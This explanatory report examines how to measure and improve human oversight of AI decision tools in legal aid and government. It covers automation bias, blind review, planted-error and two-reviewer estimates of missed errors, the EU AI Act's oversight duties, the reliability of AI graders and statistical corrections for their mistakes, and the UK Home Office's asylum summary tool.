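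Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 12.8 seconds less per requirement, or about a quarter less time. The researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group, or 1,428 decisions about single requirements. In 89 of those decisions, the file failed the requirement. The published rates imply roughly the following counts, and the last column shows what a reviewer who approved everything would have scored.

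| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 | 0 |
| Sound paperwork wrongly rejected | 144 | 76 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% | 94% |

The students with the assistant caught 75 defects. Approving everything would have caught none, but it would have been at least as accurate overall, because about 94% of the decisions should have been approvals. Most of the improvement over the unaided students came from fewer false alarms. The students with the assistant also caught eight more defects, but six of these concerned a single requirement, that a creditor must not ask for more than the original complaint did. Of the 11 defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, students caught 9 with the assistant and 8 without it. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the assistant saves time and prevents false alarms,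 and weaker evidence that it helps people find errors they would otherwise miss.

The students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes. For every requirement, though, there were a few cases where students working without the assistant got the right answer and students using it accepted a wrong recommendation. This automation bias was small, and the benefit of correct recommendations outweighed it.

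The real court would probably see different results. Its staff have more experience than the students, but they spend about four minutes on each case and don't work from the same explicit checklist. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist alone may have improved the students' accuracy. That would help explain why even the unaided students rejected so many more defective cases than the court had.

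### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The surest way to prevent anchoring is blind review, in which the reviewer can't see what the system or an earlier reviewer decided. An office can combine it with ordinary review as follows:

1. The caseworker reads the file, then records her decision and the main reason for it.
2. The software reveals the system's recommendation.
3. She keeps or changes her decision, and the software stores both versions.

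Suppose a caseworker decides 100 cases before seeing the system's recommendations, and her decisions match the recommendations in 80 of them. After seeing the recommendations, she changes her mind in 15 of the other 20, which raises agreement to 95%. A senior panel reads those 15 files and finds that her first decision was wrong in 9 and right in 6, so the recommendations corrected 9 mistakes and caused 6. A manager who saw only the final decisions would see 95% agreement but could not tell that the recommendations had corrected or caused any mistakes.

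If a caseworker must decide every case herself before seeing the system's recommendation, the system saves her little time. A sensible compromise is to hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases and in every case where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as the refusal of a tenant with an imminent hearing. The random sample also provides the blind verdicts that an audit needs.

### Full files and enough time

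A reviewer who sees only a summary can't notice what it leaves out. If a chatbot writes in its summary that Maria's landlord "asked her to leave" but omits the written notice, a caseworker who reads only that summary may agree that Maria has no urgent problem, because the recommendation fits the summary.

Links to the original documents help reviewers. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time the students needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone made them neither faster nor better. Worledge and colleagues also cite studies which found that a model's free-form explanation can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, while evidence that people can check tends to reduce it.

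A highlighted quotation can prove that a complaint gives the date of the last payment, but it can't rule out a different date on another page. The default-judgment assistant retrieves either 4 or 10 pages for each question from files that average 55 pages, so it might miss contradictory evidence. Reviewers therefore need access to the whole file, and they most need to open it when the system reports that something is missing.

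Access is of little use without time to read. The Los Angeles court's staff have four minutes for 55 pages, or less than five seconds per page. The research assistants who prepared the trial's reference labels took 14.1 minutes per case. The court receives as many as 30,000 such requests a year, so spending ten more minutes on each would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time posts. That seems a modest amount of staff time, given that Worledge and colleagues estimate there may be more than a thousand erroneous judgments a year in Los Angeles alone.

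More time and information won't help a reviewer who focuses on the wrong facts. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. The better judges were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult, while the worse ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to how someone will behave. Training should therefore cover which facts matter, and the office should tell reviewers how their earlier overrides turned out whenever it can find out.

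### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of mistakes and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only 16% of mistakes (0.4 × 0.4) and catch the other 84% between them. They must work separately, because a second reviewer who can see the first one's decision may just agree with it. The pairs who searched pictures together did no better than people working alone. If the two reviewers disagree, a third can settle the case, but this raises the same difficulties as settling a disputed reference label.

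Many breast-screening programmes have two readers examine each mammogram. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this double screening against "catch trials", which are planted images that contain a target and are meant to keep a single reader alert. The planted images did not improve detection over double screening. An office that wants to catch more mistakes should probably spend money on a second reviewer before it tries planting errors, although planted errors are also useful for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes.

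Reviewing every decision twice doubles the work, so most offices could reserve the second review for refusals in urgent cases and a random sample of the other decisions.

### Equal effort for either answer

Staff under pressure tend to choose whichever answer takes less work. With IPIC, the Home Office's immigration tool, that may well be accepting the recommendation, since officials reportedly have to explain only their rejections. Privacy International learned this from documents the Home Office disclosed, and also found that officials have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

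The Home Office gave the ICO a more reassuring account. It said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that accepting a recommendation has no effect until a member of staff enters the action in a separate casework system. The ICO accepted this account, noting that the user guides supported it.

Both accounts can be true, because a manual can encourage people to reject bad recommendations while the software makes rejection slower. Accepting a recommendation also adds some work, since an extra step follows. But the claim about explanations rests on one campaign group's reading of the documents, and the group gives no figures on how often officials reject recommendations. It is reasonable to infer that the design pushes officials towards acceptance, though nobody appears to have tested this.

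The shorter period for changing an acceptance seems hard to justify. If Fleck and Mitroff are right that people catch more when they can correct a hasty answer, officials need at least as long to reconsider an acceptance as a rejection.

Reviewers' reasons help developers find faults. A simple approach is to ask for a reason whether staff accept or reject the software's answer. Staff may paste the same sentence into every acceptance, so it would be better to ask for the fact that decides the case, such as the applicant's monthly income and the page where it appears. The software also shouldn't treat unreviewed items as approved. In the law-student trial, any requirement that a student hadn't reached after ten minutes automatically counted as satisfied. That rule is workable in an experiment, but a live system should send unfinished cases back to the queue.

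### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An office can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some in their queue. It chooses cases with indisputable answers, reverses the recommendations and mixes these cases in with the others. Someone who does not review cases keeps a list of the planted errors and removes any that reviewers miss before they affect anyone.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%. In the same batch of files, they also find 12 real errors. If they are equally good at spotting real and planted errors, those 12 are 60% of all the real ones:

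real errors = 12 / 0.60 = 20

So about eight real errors remain in the batch. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 46% to 72%. That puts the total number of real errors between 17 and 26, before allowing for chance in how many of them the reviewers found.

The greater danger is that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Staff who invent errors will think of mistakes they know about, such as an income typed with an extra zero. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the 12 real errors they found are 30% of 40, and 28 remain. Real mistakes from past audits make better test cases than invented ones, although they may also be easier to spot than average because an audit caught them.

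False alarms make the estimate too high. If a panel decides that 3 of the 12 "real errors" were correct recommendations, the estimate falls from 20 to 15.

Planting errors also means that reviewers encounter errors more often. In a batch of 1,000 recommendations with 20 real errors, 2% are wrong. After the office adds 50 recommendations with planted errors, 70 of 1,050 are wrong, or 6.7%. If people are more alert when errors are more common, reviewers will catch a larger share than usual. The estimate of 20 real errors may still be sound, because the extra alertness applies to real and planted errors alike. But the 60% catch rate would be too high for an ordinary week without planted errors. Spreading the 50 planted errors over several months would reduce this problem.

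### Estimating unseen errors from two reviewers

The second method needs no planted errors. Biologists use a version of it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose two reviewers independently read the same files. The first finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, and 12 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer therefore found 12 of the second's 20, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the errors, and she found 24, the total is 40. In general:

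total errors = (first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count) / number found by both

Here the estimated total is 24 × 20 / 12 = 40 errors. Together the reviewers found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, so about 8 remain undetected. Chance alone could easily put the estimate off by eight or nine in either direction, though the true total can't be less than the 32 already found.

The formula assumes that the two reviewers' successes are independent, but they often aren't, because some errors are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 55 errors, 15 obvious and 40 subtle. Each reviewer finds 12 of the obvious ones. The first also finds 12 of the subtle ones, and the second finds 8. On average, their lists will share 9.6 obvious errors and 2.4 subtle ones. The reviewers have again found 24 and 20 errors, with 12 in common, so the formula again gives 40, but they have missed 23 errors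 instead of 8.

The next table adds two other ways to go wrong.

| Situation | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers work independently | 40 | 40 |
| Some errors are much easier to spot | 40 | 55 |
| The second reviewer sees the first one's notes, so 18 errors are on both lists | 27 | 40 |
| Four of the first reviewer's unshared finds are false alarms | 40 | 33 |

The third row shows why the reviewers must not see each other's work. The second reviewer copies most of the first one's findings, so the calculation suggests that hardly anything is left to find.

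Reviewers who specialise cause the opposite problem. If one checks only incomes and the other only court dates, their lists of errors will barely overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total.

The estimate also leaves out any kind of error that both reviewers fail to recognise, such as the wrongful refusal of subtenants. Planted errors can test for such a blind spot, but only if somebody already suspects it. An outside reviewer who trained elsewhere is more likely to find one that nobody in the office suspects.

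### Can human oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

Many policymakers respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to review them. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that this requirement is quickly becoming the default safeguard in the United States, in both a White House policy framework and state legislation.

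Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence shows people generally can't, since they accept wrong advice and override good advice. A policy that relies on their oversight therefore makes a tool look safe without making it safer, and lets an agency justify adopting a faulty or controversial tool by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official for not catching it.

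Green would replace these rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the plan and approve or reject it.

The law students caught most of their assistant's mistakes, which suggests that people can oversee a system reasonably well under the right conditions. But the students had training, a checklist and ten minutes per case, whereas staff at the court they were imitating have four minutes. The trial therefore supports Green's demand for evidence, while casting doubt on any claim that human review is bound to fail.

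Another objection is that Green holds automated decisions to a standard that existing ones don't meet. The Los Angeles court approved defective claims without any AI, and even a mediocre tool might have reduced their number. This is a fair reason to compare a new tool with current practice, but it doesn't answer the point about legitimacy, because an agency can use the promise of human review to avoid making that comparison.

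Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can serve purposes besides catching mistakes, such as treating those affected with dignity or taking responsibility for the outcome. A refused tenant may reasonably want someone to hear her out even if that person never changes a decision. But an office that keeps a reviewer for this reason shouldn't also claim that the reviewer makes the system more accurate unless it has measured what share of errors the reviewer catches.

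Green's main conclusion seems right for public agencies that make decisions about people's liberty, homes or income. His remedy is harder to apply to a small legal charity, which has no obvious public process for approving software. Such a charity could still test its reviewers with planted errors before adopting a program, and publish the results.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, and AI that helps officials examine asylum applications. Public bodies' tools for deciding who is eligible for essential public services are on the list too, which might cover some state legal-aid schemes. An independent charity's intake chatbot may well fall outside it. (IPIC does, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.)

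Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
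- stop the system safely.

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply to courts, asylum and public services from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

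Article 14 directly addresses one of Green's concerns by requiring more than an official who can reject the system's output. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A developer could supply a clear interface, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and the court's staff might still have only four minutes per case.

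## Can an AI grader stretch a small number of expert judgments?

Careful human review takes time that few offices have. The 200-case audit of the hypothetical legal-aid service would take up to 100 hours, while an AI grader can read all 6,000 refusals at little cost. But the grader makes mistakes, so its verdicts can't simply replace the experts'. An evaluator can combine the two sets of verdicts, which sometimes gives a more precise estimate of the error rate than the experts' verdicts alone.

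### Setting up a grader

The evaluator writes a prompt that contains the applicant's account, the office's rules, the triage system's decision and the criteria for judging it. For the refusal of Maria Lopez, one criterion might be that the system applied the income limit for a household of three, and another that it considered her notice to leave. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the grader one criterion at a time and asks for an explanation and a true-or-false verdict. If a criterion has several parts, the verdict is true only when the output meets all of them. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead asks for a single score, for example from 1 to 5 for how complete a summary is.

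A grader can also compare two cases, for example to decide which of two tenants needs help sooner. Comparisons produce a ranking, but they can't show how many refusals are wrong, because the better of two decisions may still be a mistake. An evaluator needs judgments of individual cases to estimate an error rate.

Small details of a grader's set-up affect its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues tested two graders on answers to medical and scientific questions. Asking about all the criteria at once saved time but made the verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller grader more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. This may be because a weak model can write a faulty explanation and then base its verdict on it.

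Unlike the graders in *Magis-Bench*, a triage grader usually has no marking guide, so it has to work out the right decision itself. It is likely to fail on the same difficult cases as the system it is checking.

### Graders that repeat themselves

A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it grades the same case, and valid if its verdicts are right. Reliability is much easier to measure because doing so requires no experts.

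Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders, which chose the better of two responses in three public tests. MT-Bench records which chatbot answer people preferred, JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong, and RewardBench pairs a good response with a worse one. The researchers also showed graders the same pairs in both orders. A grader that ignores the order should pick the first response half the time. Position bias is the difference between how often a grader actually picks the first response and one half, so a bias of 0.19 means the grader favoured one position about 69% of the time.

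| Grader | Agreement with itself (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Kappa with correct answers (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 0.61 |

Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most consistent grader across repeated runs, but it had the strongest position bias and one of the lowest scores for correctness. On JudgeBench, swapping the order of the two responses changed 37% of its verdicts, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. An office that compares applicants in pairs should run every comparison in both orders and have a person review any pair for which the verdict changes.

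On MT-Bench, the graders agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't fully explain it. If the three possible labels (first, second or tie) are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably explain the rest. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, and kappa seems to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on only about 67% of all comparisons. A legal-aid office would inflate its grader's score in the same way if it left out the files on which its experts were unsure.

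A good result on one test also says little about another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Neither test contains refusals by legal-aid offices, so an office can't choose a grader from a public league table and assume that it will work. (The researchers also switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered some scores.)

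Graders seem to favour long answers less than they did in earlier studies. On MT-Bench, none of the 21 graders showed more than a very weak preference for length, but Norman and colleagues used only one prompt for these comparisons and warn against assuming that the bias has disappeared everywhere.

Correcting for a suspected bias can do harm. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a dataset in which the reference ranking itself favoured longer answers. After correcting for length, the method found 52% of the two best answers, down from 58%. In legal aid, a long application may contain more evidence that the person qualifies. The evaluator should check whether experts share the grader's preference before correcting for it.

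### Grading legal answers without a key

The closest legal evidence concerns questions about contracts. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's answer. The lawyers said they break it into separate claims, check each claim against the contract, decide whether it is relevant and look for omissions. The researchers then had a language model follow the same procedure. The model needs the contract but no reference answer, and it labels each claim correct, incorrect or irrelevant and adds any important point that is missing.

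The next table shows how closely its scores followed those of human lawyers. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the lawyers scored | Contracts from the company's own data | Public contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Relevance | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The method did better than every alternative the researchers tried, but most of these correlations are weak. Its scores for correctness matched the lawyers' exactly in 95% of the company's cases and 88% of the public ones, but a grader that approved every answer would have done about as well, because more than 90% of the answers were typically fully correct. The high correlation on public contracts also calls for caution, because those answers contained so few mistakes that the researchers added 20 faulty answers of their own, and invented mistakes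 may be easier to spot than real ones.

Two lawyers who scored the same answers agreed on correctness 77% of the time, and 88% when they used the tool's list of claims. They agreed on relevance only 53% of the time without the list and 54% with it, so no grader could match both lawyers on relevance for more than about half of the answers.

Enguehard and colleagues propose that lawyers skip the answers the grader scores highly, which would save up to 50% of review time on the company's contracts and 30% on the public ones. The saving is worthwhile only if nearly all the skipped answers are correct, so lawyers would still have to check a random sample of them. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services and Robin AI, a legal-software company. They used one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade another version's answers so that the model would not favour its own work, but models from the same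 company tend to share mistakes. A contract question is also easier to check than a refusal, because the contract contains the answer, whereas a short intake form may not.

### Accurate grades and useful grades

Zhang and colleagues found that a more accurate grader is not always more useful. They used graders' verdicts to train small language models, which produced several answers to each question and learned to favour those with higher grades. When the larger of the two graders scored answers from 0 to 10 instead of marking them true or false, its judgments became less accurate in all four settings. Yet the models trained on the scores did better in seven of eight comparisons.

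This is probably because fine-grained scores produce fewer ties. If a grader marks eight answers "true", the model learns nothing from them, but it can learn from scores of 6, 7 and 9 which answers to prefer.

This finding needs independent confirmation with human judges. The "correct" verdicts came from a majority vote of three AI models, and another AI model graded the trained models' answers. If AI models share a bias toward a certain kind of answer, both the verdicts and the grades would be skewed toward it. Some of the differences between scores and verdicts were also small.

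In triage, a grader that scores every refusal from 0 to 10 may be too harsh overall, so the share of refusals it marks as wrong would be a poor estimate of the true error rate. Staff could still use the scores to decide which files to read first, because only their order matters for that. To estimate the error rate, the office has to correct for the grader's harshness.

### Correcting the grader with a random sample

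*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) provides a general way to do this. Survey statisticians have long used the simplest version, called the difference estimator.

Let Y be an expert's verdict on a refusal, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right, and let f be the grader's verdict on the same scale. Over all 6,000 refusals, the following is true however good or bad the grader is:

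average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

The office knows the average of f because the grader has graded every file. It doesn't know the average of Y − f, but can estimate that by having experts check a random sample.

Suppose the grader flags 5% of the 6,000 refusals as wrong. In the earlier audit of 200 random refusals, experts found 8 wrong. The grader flagged 12 of the same 200.

1. The grader's average over all cases is 5%.
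2. In the sample, the experts' average is 4% and the grader's is 6%, so the average difference is −2 percentage points.
3. The corrected estimate is 5% − 2% = 3%.

The service therefore wrongly declined about 180 people, and its recall is about 95%.

The grader flagged 6% of the sample but only 5% of all refusals, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a larger share of wrong refusals than the full set. The method adjusts for this, so its estimate is lower than the experts' own 4%.

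The correction removes the grader's bias on average, but chance still affects the result. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, and is about half the 95% margin of error. For n expert checks and N graded cases, it is:

standard error = √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

Suppose 6 of the 12 flags were false and the grader missed 2 of the 8 wrong refusals. It then disagreed with the experts on 8 cases, and the variance of the differences is 8/200 − 0.02² = 0.0396. The standard error is √(0.0396/200 + 0.0475/6,000), or 1.4 percentage points. The experts' verdicts alone have a standard error of √(0.0384/200), also 1.4 points, so grading the 6,000 files did not make the estimate more precise.

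A better grader makes a real difference. The next table adds one that raises only 2 false flags and misses 1 wrong refusal.

| | Weaker grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among all 6,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Flagged among the 200 checked | 12 | 9 |
| False flags | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong refusals missed | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated elusion rate | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Standard error | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |
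| Expert checks needed for the same precision without a grader | about 190 | about 460 |

With the stronger grader, 200 expert checks are worth slightly more than 400 without a grader. The 0.9-point figure is uncertain because it depends on only three disagreements. Two more disagreements would have raised it to about 1.2 points.

### Why 96% accuracy may not be enough

The weaker grader matched the experts on 192 of 200 refusals, or 96%. But the experts found only 8 wrong refusals, so a grader that never flagged anything would also have matched them on 192. As a rough rule, when wrong refusals are rare, the method helps if the grader disagrees with the experts on fewer cases in the sample than the number of wrong refusals the experts find there. The stronger grader meets this condition with 3 disagreements, but the weaker one, with 8, does not.

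The original method can be less precise than the experts' verdicts alone when the grader is inaccurate. *PPI++* (2023) improves on it by weighting the grader according to its quality. With a weight of one half, the weaker grader's flags would move the estimate only half as far from the experts' 4%, to 3.5%. The standard error would fall to 1.1 points, about the same as 300 expert checks alone would give. A useless grader would get a weight near zero, leaving the experts' estimate almost unchanged.

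Another approach, used in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), is to estimate how often the grader catches wrong refusals and how often it raises false alarms. The sampling audit's correction for experts' mistakes also works for a grader. The weaker grader caught 6 of 8 wrong refusals and falsely flagged 6 of 192 correct ones, so the elusion rate would be (0.05 − 0.031) / (0.75 − 0.031), or 2.6%. That is close to 3%, but the catch rate is based on only 8 cases and could be anywhere from 41% to 93%.

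All of these corrections require the office to choose the 200 cases at random from all the refusals that the grader read, not just the ones it flagged.

The office must also finish designing the grader before it uses the sample, for the same reason that lawyers need fresh documents after they rewrite a prompt. Li and colleagues train a program to predict, for each case, which of ten graders will agree with human experts, and use only those predicted most likely to agree. An office could try this, but it would need separate sets of expert verdicts for training the program and for the correction.

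Prediction-powered inference estimates what the experts would have said if they had read all 6,000 files. If they would wrongly confirm the refusal of every subtenant, the corrected estimate will include the same error. The method also corrects only the overall rate, so the office still doesn't know which of the grader's 300 flags are right. A correction based on all applicants may also be wrong for those who speak little English, if the grader makes more mistakes on their files.

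### A limit on how much a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. At best, 200 expert labels combined with such a grader are as informative as 400 expert labels alone.

Some arithmetic shows why, for verdicts that are simply right or wrong. Suppose 240 of the 6,000 refusals are wrong, so the triage system is right on 96% of them. A grader that is also right on 96% makes 240 mistakes. In the best case, it catches all 240 wrong refusals and its mistakes are all false flags, so it flags 480 refusals and only half of those flags are right.

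If an evaluator gives the grader the best possible weight, the gain depends on the correlation between its flags and the experts' verdicts, written ρ:

equivalent number of expert checks = n / (1 − ρ²)

In this best case ρ² is 0.48, so 200 expert checks combined with the grader give about as much precision as 384 expert checks alone. A grader that also missed some wrong refusals would add less precision.

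The limit does not apply to a grader that is more accurate than the system. The stronger grader in the earlier table was right about 98.5% of the sampled refusals and the system about 96%, which is how it could more than double the value of the experts' work. (A grader that was nearly always wrong would escape the limit too, since the evaluator could reverse its verdicts.)

The limit matters most for people who test the newest language models, because they may have no better model to use as a grader. Legal triage is sometimes easier, because an office might use written rules or a small, cheap model for intake and a leading model as the grader. It could also give the grader documents that the intake system never saw. But if the office already uses the best available model for intake, the limit probably applies, and asking that model to grade its own refusals would be worse. Mistakes that the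 grader shares with the intake system don't bias the corrected estimate, because the experts find them in the sample, but they lower ρ.

Doubling is also an optimistic target, since the savings in Dorner and colleagues' own experiments were smaller than the limit allows. A reduction of half would still be worthwhile for the hypothetical service because it would save up to 50 hours.

### When may a model replace a reviewer?

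An office may want to go further and let a model take the place of one of its human reviewers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a statistical test for this decision. The test does not need correct answers, only several people's opinions on the same cases:

1. At least three reviewers label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen cases, and so does the model.
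2. The evaluator sets one reviewer aside, say Ana, and checks for each case whether Ana or the model agrees better with the remaining reviewers.
3. The evaluator counts the cases in which the model does at least as well as Ana, and those in which Ana does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
4. Because people cost more than models, the evaluator subtracts an allowance from Ana's share, then tests whether the model's share is significantly higher than what is left.
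5. The evaluator repeats this for each reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Ana does better than the model on 6 of 100 cases, the model does better on 4, and they tie on 90. The model is at least as good as Ana in 94% of cases, and Ana is at least as good as the model in 96%. With an allowance of 10 percentage points, the model has to beat 86%, which is Ana's 96% minus 10, and its 94% is well above that. The test deliberately lets a model pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces, but the office has to decide how much accuracy it will give up to save money.

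Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. The result depended on the model and the prompt, so it doesn't mean that models in general can replace people.

Few legal-aid offices have three people who have all read the same 100 files. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same reviewers label every case. The test repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each case and replaces one with the model's label. The model passes if agreement within these mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than agreement within all-human panels. In the paper's experiments on real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups.

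Both tests use the reviewers' shared opinion as the standard, so a model scores higher if it repeats their shared mistakes. The original test also has a serious weakness when wrong refusals are rare. Suppose 4 of 100 refusals are wrong, and Ana and two colleagues each catch all 4 but also raise one false alarm. A model that approves every refusal does worse than Ana on the 4 wrong refusals, better on her false alarm and equally well on the other 95. It is at least as good as Ana in 96% of cases, and she is at least as good as the model in 99%. The same 10-point allowance lowers the score the model has to beat to 89%, so it passes against all three reviewers without catching any of the wrong refusals.

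Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for imbalanced labels and suggest a stricter pass mark where the stakes are high. An office could also remove the allowance, which would make the model that approves everything fail. Safer still would be to run the test on a set where past audits found about half the refusals to be wrong, and to require the model to catch as many of those errors as the reviewers do.

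## What did the checks on the UK asylum summary tool measure?

The Home Office has three sources of information about errors in an AI tool it uses to summarise asylum interviews. Specialists read every summary in a pilot, other experts read some summaries after the launch, and caseworkers can report mistakes to an inbox. The three sources give very different impressions of how often the tool goes wrong.

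The tool, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker then decides whether to grant the applicant asylum. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

ACS supports a caseworker's judgement rather than triaging claims, and the Home Office says nobody can decide a claim with it alone. But it selects facts for a busy reader, much as a triage system selects cases, and one of its worst possible mistakes is to leave out something important. No answer key lists the facts that each summary should contain. Claimants would often know what was missing, but Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that they never see the summary, although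 they can correct the record of their interview. The Home Office doesn't specifically tell them that it used AI.

### A pilot without the bad summaries

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week rounds of testing in 2024. Both took place in the same two offices, which the department picked because they were available.

| | With summaries | Without summaries |
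|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, May to June | 60 | 15 |
| Caseworkers, September to October | 45 | 15 |
| Cases logged over both rounds | 334 | 95 |

Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes less on each transcript, a 32% reduction, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office doesn't say how it divided them between the groups or whether the groups' transcripts were equally long.

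Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The department doesn't give the number of summaries removed, but with 334 logged cases it was probably around 30.

Reviewers then checked a small sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion in each group. They didn't attribute any of the faulty decisions to the tool. The Home Office concluded that ACS "did not impact on decision quality".

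The pilot could not have shown how a bad summary affects a decision, because specialists removed the ones they recognised as bad before caseworkers saw them. Since the launch, most caseworkers have apparently been using summaries that no specialist has read.

Removing the bad summaries may also have exaggerated the time saving. If they came mostly from long or confusing transcripts, removing them took some of the slowest cases out of the group with summaries but not out of the comparison group.

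Even with the bad summaries left in, the pilot would have been too small to measure their effect. If one in five of those 30 summaries had led to a wrong decision, there would have been six more wrong decisions among the 334, an increase of less than two percentage points. Asylum decisions normally vary so much in quality that a difference of this size would be undetectable. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a database on European asylum systems, reports that only 52% of decisions met the Home Office's standards in internal checks in 2024. At about that level of quality, a comparison of 334 decisions with 95 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, even if reviewers examine every case. With 50 decisions from each group, the margin would be about 20 points.

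The evaluation also included a survey, which had 26 usable responses. Only 42% of respondents thought the summaries gave them the right amount of information, and 23%, about six people, were not fully confident in them. Ministers and critics have both repeated the 23% figure.

### What happened to the other 19 summaries?

ACS went into operation on 27 April 2026. Illingworth quotes freedom-of-information replies showing that the Home Office's subject-matter experts had checked 203 summaries by the end of July. They passed 139 and failed 45 (22%), which leaves 19 unaccounted for.

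The experts hold a second review of any summary that fails the first or that somebody flags. The other 19 were probably flagged summaries that had neither passed nor failed. If so, 64 summaries needed a second review, but only 56 had one. The other eight may still have been waiting. The published figures don't confirm this explanation, and Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Open Rights Group also found the procedure unclear.

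Of the 56 summaries in the second review, 30 failed. Open Rights Group divides those 30 by all 203 summaries to get a failure rate of 15%. If the second review is final and eight summaries had yet to undergo it, the eventual failure rate would be between 15% and 19%.

Apparently, no one rechecked the summaries that passed the first time. The researchers left the same gap when they rechecked labels in Missouri and Oregon.

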